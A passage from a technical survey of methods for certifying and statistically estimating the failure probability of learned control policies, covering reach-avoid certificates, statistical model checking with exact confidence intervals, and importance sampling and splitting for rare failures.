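and this has to be negative until the system reaches the target. The second term arises because noise raises the average of any function that curves upwards. Suppose the corridor robot now drifts towards its dock at 0.5 metres per second, with a noise strength of 0.5. For $V(x)=e^{3(x-3)}$, the rate is $(-1.5+1.125)\,V(x)$, which is negative. The probability of reaching the stairs before the dock is therefore at most $e^{-15}$, or about $3\times10^{-7}$.

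Neustroev and colleagues add a second pair of levels inside the target to bound the probability that the system stays there after arriving. Their networks need smooth activation functions, because a ReLU has no usable second derivative. They tested the method on a pendulum and a two-variable random process, where verification took on average about 15 and 21 seconds, respectively.

Their policies compute the action directly from the time and the state. A software policy that draws a new action 20 times a second does not fit this model, because it holds each random action for a twentieth of a second. *Reach-Avoid Certificates for Contact-based Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2026) covers a related case, in which the system moves continuously but the policy acts only at moments of contact. It also uses the certificate to filter actions. At each contact, the system keeps a proposed action only if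 the expected certificate value does not rise, and otherwise uses a fallback policy that meets this condition. The same filter could check each action sampled from a stochastic policy, as long as it can compute the expected value in time.

### Training until the conditions hold

In the learner–verifier loop, training on sample states does not prove that the certificate is valid, so a verifier must check it separately. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) build the proof into the training for continuous-time systems. They divide the state space into cells, compute the worst possible violation of each condition in each cell, and train the network to reduce the total. When the total reaches zero, the certificate is valid everywhere. During training, they split the cells with the largest violations and merge cells that satisfy the conditions by a wide margin.

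On the two-variable random process, the new method needed 607 cells and 14 seconds to prove a success probability of 95%, compared with 92,911 cells and 54 seconds for the method of Neustroev and colleagues. On the pendulum, the new method used fewer cells but took longer. It handled up to five variables, whereas the older method ran out of memory at three, but its running time rose from 11 minutes for three variables to 71 minutes for four and almost 32 hours for five. The new method was also used to train a controller and a certificate together for a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which took about 23 hours and produced a proof that still allows a failure probability of 5%.

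For larger systems, Kong and colleagues drop the cells and fit the last layer of the certificate to random states. With a million samples, this took 94 seconds for ten variables and gave a success probability of 99.9994%. The actual guarantee is much weaker. With very high confidence, the certificate's conditions hold on all but at most 0.013% of the sampled distribution, but the 99.9994% is valid only if they hold there too. If every run passes through states in that remainder, the true failure probability could be anything.

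All of these methods need a model of the dynamics. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) confirms that samples alone are not enough in general to certify that a system reaches its target with probability 1.

### Reusing a certificate after a change

If part of the floor becomes wet, the dynamics there change and the old proof no longer applies. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025), in *VeRecycle*, show how to recover a weaker guarantee without new training. They assume only that the change affects a known region $R$, and make no assumption about what happens inside it. If the certificate's lowest value in the region, $m=\inf_{x\in R}V(x)$, is at least 1, the new guarantee is

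$$r'=\min\left(r,\;1-\frac1m\right)$$

The proof treats the whole region as a failure. Outside the region, the expected value of $V$ still falls at each decision. The system can enter it only if $V$ reaches at least $m$, which happens with probability at most $1/m$. If the corridor robot's floor is wet between 6 and 7 metres from the dock, $m$ is $8^3=512$, and the bound on the failure probability rises from $3.1\times10^{-5}$ to about 0.002. This bound holds even if the robot always slides down the stairs once it touches the water.

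In one of Lutz and colleagues' examples, a warehouse robot moves between two rooms with a proven success probability of 0.88. When a third room becomes unpredictable, VeRecycle lowers the proven probability to 0.70. The calculation needs only a lower bound on the certificate in the affected region, which makes it about a thousand times faster than training a new certificate.

The method also helps when a robot uses a sequence of policies, each with its own certificate. On a route across nine rooms, the changed room reduced the original path's guarantee to zero, but VeRecycle found a different path with a guarantee of about one in three. Across seven such changes, its average guarantee was 0.38. Training certificates from scratch gave 0.20, and refining the old ones gave 0.42 but took much more computation.

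The same argument applies to a policy that changes only inside a known region. Ordinary retraining alters a network's outputs almost everywhere, so the argument is useful only if the software uses the new network inside the region and the old one elsewhere.

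## Estimating the failure probability by running the policy

Proving a certificate requires a mathematical model of the system and becomes impractical beyond a handful of state variables. Simulation has neither restriction. If engineers can run the policy in simulation, they can count how often it reaches a failure state, whatever the size of the network. Statistical model checking turns this count into a confidence interval. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025) explain in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* that this guarantees that if one repeated the procedure many times, at least a stated share of the intervals, such as 95%, would contain the true probability.

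### Setting up the test

The test has to draw actions from the same distribution as the deployed controller, using the same sampling software. An evaluation mode that always takes the most likely action tests a different policy. This mistake is easy to make, and *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) even defines following a policy as choosing the action with the highest probability.

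The runs must also be independent. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tests policies that a vendor supplies as a black box, and for every run it resets the simulator and draws a new start state and new noise. A stochastic policy also needs new random numbers for its actions. If 100 parallel processes start from the same random seed and perform 30,000 runs each, the log will contain 3 million runs, but only 30,000 of them will differ. Counting decisions instead of runs also exaggerates the evidence, because all the decisions in a run share a history. Three thousand failure-free runs of 1,000 decisions each count as 3,000 independent trials, not 3 million.

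Every run must be counted, however it ended. If a script discards runs in which a violent collision crashed the simulator, the results omit the worst failures. A policy can also appear safe by ending its runs early. GS and colleagues therefore count a run as a failure if it exceeds its safety limit or does not achieve its goal.

Engineers should fix the start distribution, the horizon and the rule for stopping the test before they see any results.

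### How many runs a limit requires

If the failure probability is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all end without failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest $p$ that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A limit of $10^{-6}$ therefore requires about 3 million clean runs. If each run takes one second, they take 35 days on one processor core, or 50 minutes on a thousand. Aviation's limit of $10^{-7}$ per hour for hazardous failures would require 30 million clean hours, or about 3,400 years, of simulated operation.

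If some runs fail, the upper end of the Clopper–Pearson interval still gives an exact limit, with the whole 5% error allowed on that side. GS and colleagues accept a policy only if this upper limit is at or below the permitted failure probability. Meeting a limit of $10^{-6}$ then takes the following numbers of runs:

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Chance of passing if $p=5\times10^{-7}$ | Chance of passing if $p=10^{-7}$ |
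|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 46% | 99% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% | over 99.9% |

A policy whose failure probability is half the maximum allowed still fails the shortest test 78% of the time. A longer test that allows a few failures is no more likely to pass an unsafe policy, and it rejects fewer safe ones. But the engineers have to choose a row before the test begins.

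Estimating the probability takes far more runs than showing that it is below a limit. The estimate $k/n$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Divided by $p$, this gives a relative error of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

A relative error of 10% requires $np=100$, or about 100 observed failures. For $p=10^{-6}$, that means 100 million runs, which would take one core more than three years. This 10% is one standard deviation. A 95% interval that extends 10% to either side takes about 384 million runs. Engineers can reduce the number of runs by simulating from a distribution in which failures are more common and correcting the estimate for the change.

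### Choosing the interval

The textbook interval, known as the Wald interval, relies on a normal approximation:

$$\frac{k}{n}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{(k/n)(1-k/n)}{n}}$$

The normal-approximation interval has zero width when no failures are observed, so ten clean runs would give a failure probability of exactly zero, with no margin of error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) show in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that normal approximations also fail for averages that depend on rare events. In one small model, a nominal 95% interval from 500 runs contained the true average only about 39% of the time.

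Hoeffding's bound is sound, but it is wasteful for rare failures. To show with confidence $1-\delta$ that the true probability exceeds the observed share of failures by less than $\varepsilon$, it requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With 95% confidence and $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$, Hoeffding's bound requires 1.5 trillion runs, compared with 3 million for the exact method. Hoeffding's bound requires more because it allows for as much variance as a fair coin flip, whereas outcomes vary very little when failures are rare. The gap is smaller for common events. To estimate a probability to within 0.01 at 95% confidence, Budde and colleagues calculate 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's bound and at most 9,701 with Clopper–Pearson, which they recommend. Hoeffding's bound is still useful for quantities other than yes-or-no outcomes, such as the total reward of a run, and GS and colleagues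 use it for those.

### Stopping early

Here too, stopping a test as soon as its interval is satisfactory makes the stated confidence invalid. Suppose a policy's failure probability is exactly $10^{-6}$. An engineer accepts it if 3 million runs produce no failures. Otherwise, she continues to 4.74 million runs and accepts it if there has been at most one failure. If there have been more, she continues to 6.3 million and accepts it if there have been at most two. Each check on its own would accept this policy 5% of the time, but together they accept it 9.4% of the time. If she keeps adding such checks indefinitely, she will eventually accept it with probability 1.

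Budde and colleagues found this error in widely used software. Of ten tools that determine the number of runs needed for a user-specified precision, only two used a provably sound method by default, and both used Hoeffding's bound.

One remedy is to divide the permitted error among the checks. D'Argenio and colleagues give each batch of simulations a fixed share of the error that remains. With a share of one half and a total of 5%, the first check gets 2.5%, the second 1.25% and so on, so the sum never exceeds 5%. The first check then needs 3.7 million clean runs instead of 3 million. Kueffner and colleagues' confidence sequences allow a check after every run.

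The sequential probability ratio test also allows constant checking, but it returns a verdict instead of an interval. The engineer picks an unacceptable failure probability $p_1$ and a clearly acceptable one $p_0$, and after each run computes how much better $p_1$ explains the results than $p_0$ does:

$$\Lambda=\left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

She accepts the policy when $\Lambda$ falls to 1/20 and rejects it when $\Lambda$ rises to 20. This limits to 5% the chance of accepting a policy whose failure probability is at or above $p_1$, or rejecting one whose failure probability is at or below $p_0$. With $p_1=10^{-6}$ and $p_0=10^{-7}$, she accepts after 3.3 million runs if none fails, and each failure adds about 2.6 million runs to that requirement. Two failures within the first 1.8 million runs lead to rejection, so the test saves the most runs on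 bad policies. If the failure probability is between $p_0$ and $p_1$, either verdict is possible, and Budde and colleagues consider the test sound only if the user accepts this range as its margin of error.

### Deep statistical model checking

Gros and colleagues applied this approach to neural policies and named it deep statistical model checking. A simulator runs an MDP and calls the network to choose each action. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the method needs an executable formal model of the environment, although the network can be a black box.

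The test problem was Racetrack, in which a vehicle must cross a grid to a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step the policy picks one of nine accelerations, but the road is slippery, so the acceleration fails to take effect with probability 0.2. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Gros and colleagues estimated the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal separately for each starting cell, to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

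On one map, increasing a policy's training from 70,000 to 90,000 episodes slightly raised its average return and improved its overall probability of reaching the goal. But in an area near the start line, that probability fell below 0.25. The training curve did not show this drop, whereas the map of estimates showed where the policy needed more practice.

The method also worked on large models. When Gros and colleagues divided the same track into finer cells, the MDP grew to almost 150 million states, but the number of runs per starting cell hardly changed. The time per cell grew only in proportion to the size of the map, because the vehicle took more steps to reach the goal. Covering every cell still took a lot of computation, and the scaling study used 158,377 hours of processing time.

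These policies always took the network's top-scoring action, so all the randomness came from the road. For a stochastic policy, the simulator would instead draw the action from the network's distribution, and the rest of the method would stay the same. But an error of 0.01 would be far too large for estimating the probability of rare failures.

The 95% confidence also applies to each cell separately. On a map with 1,000 starting cells, about 50 estimates could be off by more than 0.01. The union bound corrects for this, and with 1,000 cells it multiplies the number of clean runs needed per cell by only about 3.3. The same correction works when the same runs are used to check several properties, even though their results are not independent.

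### Testing inside the training loop

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses statistical model checking to guide training. Its algorithm improves a policy by making random changes to the network's weights and moving towards those that score well on a set of scenarios. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios. Any scenario in which the policy fails joins the training set, and the cycle repeats until a test finds no failures. The final test certifies, with confidence $1-\delta$, that the policy violates the specification in a random scenario with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 1%, the zero-failure formula requires 459 runs without a failure.

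The method produced a policy for Humanoid, a simulated walking robot that is hard to control. The certificate allows the robot to fall in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of scenarios, so it is weaker than the paper's claim that the policy guarantees the robot never falls, whatever its initial state. It is still more than most published policies achieve. The policies the group tested from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection, generally failed to meet any safety guarantee.

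Each test must use newly drawn scenarios, because the binomial formulas assume that the policy was fixed before the scenarios were drawn. Suppose a policy fails in 2 of 3 million runs, and engineers retrain it until it passes all 3 million. The result no longer supports an upper limit of $10^{-6}$ on its failure probability, because the engineers selected the policy for passing those particular runs. Retraining may have fixed the two failed scenarios but broken others outside the test set.

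Even with fresh scenarios, every attempt gives a bad policy another chance to pass by luck. If each test has a 1% chance of passing an unacceptable policy, a loop that tests 20 such policies has up to an 18% chance of passing at least one. Designers can divide the 1% among the attempts, or run one final test on new scenarios after the loop ends and discard the policy if it fails.

### From the simulator to the machine

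Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, extend the loop with a region of start states that grows whenever the policy passes its test. They set both the error and the confidence parameter to 1%. Training began with a region that, according to a simplified model, a classical controller could handle. The region grew to 6.14 times its original size for a pole balanced on a cart and 224 times for a quadrotor drone. By comparison, policies trained with soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning method, broke the safety limits in 13.7% of runs for the cart and 8.6% for the drone, even when started in the original regions. Three variants designed to be safer or more stable still broke the limits in 2.6% to 48% of runs.

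The certificate bounds the average failure probability over start states drawn uniformly from the region, not the failure probability from the worst start state. An average bound of 1% would allow a policy to fail every time it starts in 1% of the region.

A uniform distribution can also be a poor match for normal use. The drone's region is a twelve-dimensional ellipsoid, so an inner ellipsoid half as wide in every dimension has only $2^{-12}$, or 1/4,096, of its volume. A test with 459 uniform starts has only about an 11% chance of including even one from that inner ellipsoid, even if the drone usually starts there, close to a steady hover.

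Another gap is the difference between the simulator and the real machine, which more runs cannot reduce. Suppose that from every state and action, the simulated and the real next state can be paired so that they differ with probability at most $\eta$. Over $k$ decisions, the two systems then part ways with probability at most $k\eta$, so

$$\text{real failure probability}\le\text{simulated failure probability}+k\eta$$

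Such results are called simulation lemmas. For 1,000 decisions, keeping the added term below $10^{-6}$ requires an $\eta$ of at most $10^{-9}$. Confirming such close agreement statistically would take billions of real observations, far more than simulator tests normally provide.

Drone policies from the first stage of training passed their statistical check in one simulator but could not complete a flight through a series of waypoints in a more detailed one. The change of simulator may not be the only reason, because the waypoints may also have taken the drone outside the small region that the check covered. The final policies completed the course in the more detailed simulator and on a real drone, where they also coped with a powerful fan that the classical controller could not handle. Training with artificial sensor and action noise produced smoother flights. These hardware tests are encouraging,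 but they cannot confirm a low failure rate, because ten flights without a failure exclude only failure probabilities above 26%.

### Checking learned certificates by simulation

Simulation can also test a learned safety certificate whose conditions nobody has proved for every state. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, compare certificates for simulated vehicles this way. They use each certificate in a safety filter, software that replaces an action if the certificate indicates it would endanger the vehicle. The same ordinary controller proposes the actions in every test. They measure the vehicle's progress as well as its safety, because a filter that always kept the vehicle stationary could be safe but useless.

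A failure rate measured this way applies only to the combination of filter and controller that was tested. If the certificate is wrong in a small region, one controller may never enter that region while another passes through it on every lap. A valid proof of the certificate would cover both controllers.

Some filters run simulations while the system is operating. *RECREG* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to decide whether to allow each proposed action. One of its options is to simulate many possible futures and count the unsafe ones. To keep the sampling error below $\varepsilon/2$ with confidence $1-\delta$, this takes

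$$m\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

simulated futures. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 95% confidence, that is about 74,000 for each check. At 20 decisions a second, the filter would have to simulate almost 1.5 million futures every second.

### Policies with memory

Ordinary statistical model checking can handle a recurrent policy's hidden state, the vector that the policy carries from one decision to the next. The software resets the hidden state at the start of each run, updates it as in deployment, and counts failures as usual.

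It is harder to find out how the policy behaves in one particular situation, such as standing next to an obstacle, after every history that could have led there, because many combinations of numbers in the hidden state never occur in practice. Marzari and Marchesini's method, RNN-ProVe, records which hidden states occur in which environment states during training, and uses these pairs to train a classifier to recognise feasible ones. To check a situation, it draws hidden states at random, discards those classified as infeasible, and counts how many of the rest lead to an undesired action.

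The total error in the guarantee is the sum of the classification and sampling errors. In the paper's example, the classifier is wrong in 1% of test cases, uncertainty about that figure adds 2%, and the random sampling of hidden states adds another 2%. For this total error of 5% with 99.9% confidence, Hoeffding's bound requires about 10,400 examples to test the classifier and the same number of accepted hidden states.

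The proof assumes that the classifier's measured error also applies to the hidden states that the method samples, which is not guaranteed. In a 4-by-4 grid world, the classifier accepted only about 13% of the sampled hidden states. If it misclassified 1% of all samples, up to about 8% of the accepted ones could be wrong. Its measured error in that experiment was 0.03%, so the effect was probably small.

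In the 4-by-4 world, where the agent has to avoid obstacles, RNN-ProVe found that 1.42% of feasible hidden states led to a violation, close to the 1.44% from a much slower exact calculation. Without the classifier's filtering, the figure was 23.87%, mostly because of hidden states that never occur. In an 8-by-8 world, RNN-ProVe gave 13.37% in about 0.02 seconds, while the slower method took over 17 minutes to give 13.01%. In a 16-by-16 world, the slower method ran out of time. RNN-ProVe gave 0.79% with an error of up to 2.61 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0% to 3.4%.

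Like the volume percentages for single decisions, these figures don't account for how often each hidden state occurs, so they are not failure probabilities. The tested policies take the highest-scoring action. For a policy that samples its actions, one could average the probability of the undesired action over the accepted hidden states instead of counting violations. But detecting probabilities near $10^{-6}$ with Hoeffding's bound would require trillions of samples, and Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that estimating very rare violations takes a lot of computation.

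With several agents, RNN-ProVe checks each one separately and reports the highest violation rate. In the experiments, two agents had to push a box together, and a violation meant that an agent in front of the box did not push. The reported rates were 1.18% in a 10-by-10 world and 1.73% in a 20-by-20 world, with errors of up to about 2 percentage points. The team fails if either agent fails, so the team's failure rate can be higher than the reported rate. If both agents had a rate of 1.73%, at least one could fail in up to 3.46% of cases.

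## Sampling rare failures on purpose

When failures are rare, nearly all runs of a plain simulation end safely and add little to the estimate of the failure probability. Importance sampling changes the probabilities in the simulator so that failures become common, then corrects the result for the change. Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities but copies the runs that come closest to failure. Either method can replace millions of runs with thousands. If used badly, either can also give a failure probability that is far too low, with a misleadingly small margin of error.

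### The weight of a run

Suppose the simulator draws actions from a changed policy $\tilde\pi$ instead of $\pi$, and next states from $\tilde P$ instead of $P$. These changed distributions form the proposal. Some runs now occur more often than they should, and others less often. To correct for this, we multiply each run by a weight, which is its true probability divided by its probability under the proposal. Both are products over the $T$ decisions, and the probability of the start state cancels:

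$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\tilde\pi(a_t|s_t)}\cdot\frac{P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{\tilde P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}$$

The estimate is the total weight of the failing runs divided by the total number of runs. It is correct on average as long as the proposal gives a positive probability to every failing run that can occur. A failing run with true probability $p(\tau)$ and proposal probability $q(\tau)$ contributes $q(\tau)\cdot p(\tau)/q(\tau)=p(\tau)$ to the expected estimate, and these contributions add up to the failure probability.

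Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, write the weight of each step in this form. If engineers change only the action probabilities, the environment's factors all equal 1. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, point out that engineers then don't need to know $P$, so a simulator that only produces samples is enough. Changing only the action probabilities suits a stochastic policy because its network outputs the true ones.

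Most of the experiments below change the environment instead, often because the policy under test is deterministic. Changing only the environment cannot make the policy sample a rare action more often in a given state. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) treats every source of randomness, including the policy's own, as a disturbance that the tester can control.

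### From one decision to twenty

Suppose a policy makes a single decision, drawing an unsafe action with probability 0.0001, and this action always causes a failure. If the simulator draws it half the time instead, each failing run has a weight of $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$. The weighted result of a run is then 0.0002 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean and standard deviation are both 0.0001, so 100 runs give a relative error of 10%. Plain simulation needs about a million runs to reach the same relative error.

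The same change is disastrous if the simulator makes it at each of 20 decisions. The second moment of the weight (the average of its square) is

$$\left(\frac{0.9999^2}{0.5}+\frac{0.0001^2}{0.5}\right)^{20}\approx 1.04\times10^6$$

although the average weight is still 1. Suppose a run lasts for all 20 decisions and counts as a failure if it contains at least one unsafe action. The true failure probability is about 0.2%, almost all of it from runs with exactly one unsafe action. But the simulator now produces about ten unsafe actions per run, a combination so improbable in reality that its weight is practically zero. Runs with exactly one occur about once in 52,000 and have a weight of about 105. A test with 1,000 runs will probably include none of them and report a failure probability close to zero.

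A gentler change works much better:

| Probability of the unsafe action in the simulator | Runs for a relative error of 10% |
|---|---:|
| 0.0001 (plain simulation) | 50,000 |
| 0.5 at every decision | 5.2 million |
| 0.05 at every decision | 165 |
| 1/20, then 1/19, then 1/18 and so on, until the first unsafe action | 1 |

The last row is almost exactly the ideal proposal. In general, let $V(s)$ be the failure probability from state $s$ over the remaining decisions. The ideal proposal multiplies the true probability of each transition from $s$ to $s'$ by $V(s')/V(s)$, so transitions that make failure more likely become more common. Every simulated run then fails, and its weight is exactly the failure probability from the start. But building this proposal requires knowing $V$, whose value at the start state is the probability being estimated.

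### Learning where the failures are

Xu and colleagues' accelerated policy evaluation (APE) estimates $V$ and improves the proposal at the same time. It treats the environment as an adversary that chooses, for example, how another car accelerates. After each step, it updates its estimate of $V$ and rescales the original probability of the adversary's choice by the estimated ratio $V(s')/V(s)$. A lower limit on the changed probabilities keeps the weights bounded. In a small grid world with a failure probability of about 0.4%, APE needed 552 episodes, while plain simulation needed 19,306.

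For continuous problems, APE represents the adversary with a neural network and $V$ with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that works with little data. Xu and colleagues tested this version on a car turning left across the path of another car. The true crash probability was $1.70\times10^{-6}$. APE's estimate stabilized after about 1,000 episodes, and 75% of its simulated runs ended in a crash. Plain simulation would need about 1.76 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

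The estimates were still rough. Over five repetitions, they were too high by $1.08\times10^{-6}$ on average, with a standard deviation of $2.88\times10^{-6}$, which is larger than the failure probability itself. On a lunar-landing task with a failure probability of 0.13%, APE's overall error was about three times that of plain simulation. The driving policy tested was deterministic. Xu and colleagues write that APE also applies to stochastic policies, but its step-by-step update replaces an average over the policy's actions with the single action drawn, which is exact only for a deterministic policy.

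Corso and colleagues start from an older technique, the cross-entropy method. Each round simulates runs from the current proposal, selects those that came closest to failure, and refits the proposal to them using their weights. The threshold for selection rises until only actual failures meet it. Their proposal is a neural network that depends on the state, so fitting it resembles ordinary reinforcement learning. They also train several proposals at once and assign each run to the one most likely to produce it, which lets each proposal specialize in a different kind of failure.

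The test system was a pendulum pushed by random torques for 20 time steps, with a failure probability of about $2\times10^{-5}$. Plain simulation would produce about one failure in 50,000 runs, and its average error was about 100%. The learned method reduced the error to 10% with two proposals. Early trials with high-dimensional actions failed.

A proposal distribution can't be trained on failures until it produces some. Delecki and colleagues address this by replacing the sharp boundary between safe and failing runs with a smooth curve, so that near misses also count to some degree. They then use a Markov chain to move simulated runs gradually towards failure, and train the proposal on those runs. On four sequential systems, this gave more accurate estimates than plain simulation and earlier forms of importance sampling.

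### Failures that the proposal never visits

The most serious fault of importance sampling is that it can miss one kind of failure entirely while its apparent error stays small. The earlier steering policy, for example, has a standard deviation of 2 degrees and a safe limit of 8 degrees on either side. An engineer who has seen only a dangerous turn to the left might centre the proposal on 8 degrees left, which makes about half of the simulated draws dangerous. With 10,000 draws, she estimates a probability of $3.2\times10^{-5}$, with an apparent relative error of about 2%. The true probability is $6.3\times10^{-5}$, because dangerous turns to the right are equally likely under the policy, but her proposal produces one only about once in $10^{15}$ draws.

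If the limit on the right were 6 degrees instead of 8, the estimate would not change, but it would be more than 40 times too low. The method would still be correct on average, because a dangerous turn to the right would carry an enormous weight, but no one could run the simulation long enough to see one. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that in this kind of example, the true relative error grows exponentially as the danger zones move outwards, while the error calculated from the samples stays modest.

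Trained proposals have the same problem. When Corso and colleagues used a single proposal for the pendulum with continuous torques, it usually learned to make the pendulum fall to one side only. The estimates were 51% too low on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over ten trials, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the error. In Xu and colleagues' driving test, the cross-entropy method produced crashes at a higher rate than APE but estimated a crash probability of practically zero, so a high crash rate in the simulator is not evidence that the estimate is right.

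Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, derive an exact condition for when there are enough runs. The number of runs must be much larger than a typical real failure's probability among all real failures divided by its probability under the proposal. This ratio is about 52,000 for the 20 decisions with a 50% chance of an unsafe action, and about $10^{15}$ for a dangerous turn to the right in the steering example. However, one can evaluate the condition only for known failures.

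A common precaution is defensive sampling, which takes a fixed share of the runs from the original distribution. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show that if the original distribution supplies a share $1-\alpha$, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$. This lets them calculate an upper limit on the failure probability that is valid for a finite number of runs $N$. With confidence $1-\beta$, the limit is

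$$\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\bar Z$ is the weighted estimate and $\hat V$ is the sample variance of the weighted results. In a test with a quadrotor that failed in about 1.37% of runs, a million runs gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% for plain simulation. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) uses defensive sampling with the cross-entropy method to measure rare errors by language models.

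For very rare failures, this limit requires more runs than plain simulation. To reach $10^{-6}$ at 95% confidence, its last term requires at least 8.6 million runs even if none of them fails, whereas plain simulation needs 3 million. No proposal can beat plain simulation for every possible set of failures. Suppose all possible runs are divided into a million groups, each with a true probability of one in a million. Under any proposal, at least one group has a probability of one in a million or less. If the failures are exactly the runs in that group, importance sampling finds them no sooner than plain simulation does. Ruling out unknown failures with fewer runs therefore requires some knowledge of where failures can be.

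### Deep-PrAE's upper bound

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, gets that knowledge from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity. It describes a run by a list of random inputs, such as the strengths of several gusts of wind, and assumes that making a failing run's inputs more extreme never makes it safe. If a run with gusts of strength 2 and 3 is safe, any run with a first gust of at most 2 and a second of at most 3 must be safe too. Each safe run therefore defines a rectangle of safe inputs, and every failure must lie outside all the rectangles.

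The method first collects safe and failing runs with any available sampler, even a poor one, and trains a neural network to separate them. It then shifts the network's decision threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the rectangles proven safe. The remaining region contains every failure, along with some safe inputs.

In the second stage, Deep-PrAE estimates the probability of this larger region. It uses a mixed-integer program to find the region's dominating points, which are the most probable inputs in its different parts. The program finds them one at a time until they account for the whole region. The proposal is a mixture of Gaussian distributions, one centred on each dominating point, so it covers every part of the region. The result is an upper bound on the failure probability, up to a chosen sampling error. A badly trained network loosens the bound but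 does not invalidate it.

Arief and colleagues tested Deep-PrAE on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points and probabilities as low as $4.1\times10^{-24}$. A simple version of the cross-entropy method found only one of the points and gave estimates about 50% too low, even though its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Deep-PrAE's bounds contained the true value in every case, although its first stage used samples from that faulty method. Using the rectangles directly, without a network, produced 64 dominating points and an upper bound up to a hundred times looser.

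In a second test, a car follows another whose driver accelerates and brakes at random, with 15 random inputs over a minute. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking a crash rate of $10^{-8}$ takes about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds with Deep-PrAE, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. They describe this example as close to monotonic, but not as proven monotonic, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

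Monotonicity is an even stronger assumption for a stochastic policy. A steering error to the left can cancel an error to the right at the previous decision, so a larger error is not always more dangerous. When the policy chooses from a finite list of actions, a larger random input selects an action further down the list, which need not be more dangerous. The 2021 theory also requires Gaussian inputs, although *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea of dominating points to other distributions whose extreme values are sufficiently rare.

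### Importance splitting

Importance splitting reaches a rare failure in stages and doesn't alter any probabilities. It needs an importance function, which assigns a higher number to states from which failure is more likely. For a car, this might be how close it is to the vehicle ahead. Engineers choose a series of increasing levels, the last of which is failure. If $p_k$ is the probability that a run that has reached one level goes on to reach the next, the failure probability is

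$$p=p_1\,p_2\cdots p_K$$

In the simplest version, the program starts $n$ runs and saves the state of each one that reaches the first level. It then starts $n$ new runs from the saved states and repeats this for every level. The fraction of runs that succeed at each level estimates $p_k$, and the product of these fractions estimates $p$.

Suppose there are six levels with a probability of 0.1 each, so that $p=10^{-6}$, and the program starts 1,000 runs at each level. If the stages are independent, the squared relative errors add up:

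$$\sqrt{6\cdot\frac{1-0.1}{1{,}000\cdot0.1}}\approx 0.23$$

These 6,000 runs give a relative error of about 23%, which plain simulation would need more than 18 million runs to match. The true error of splitting is usually somewhat larger because runs that start from the same saved state share a history, and because some saved states are closer to failure than others at the same level.

The error depends on the number of levels. With two levels of probability 0.001 and 3,000 runs each, it rises to 82%, and there is a 10% chance that at one of the levels every run fails to get through. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) recommends moderate probabilities for this reason, and warns that levels that are too easy to reach add computation. Having too many levels does less harm than having too few. Twenty levels of probability 0.5 with 300 runs each give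 an error of about 26%.

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets the levels during the simulation. It repeatedly drops the runs with the lowest scores and replaces them with copies of better ones, which continue from the point where they passed the current level. According to *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to finance, the estimated failure probability is correct on average as long as every failure state has at least the final score. The estimate varies less when the score follows the real route to failure more closely.

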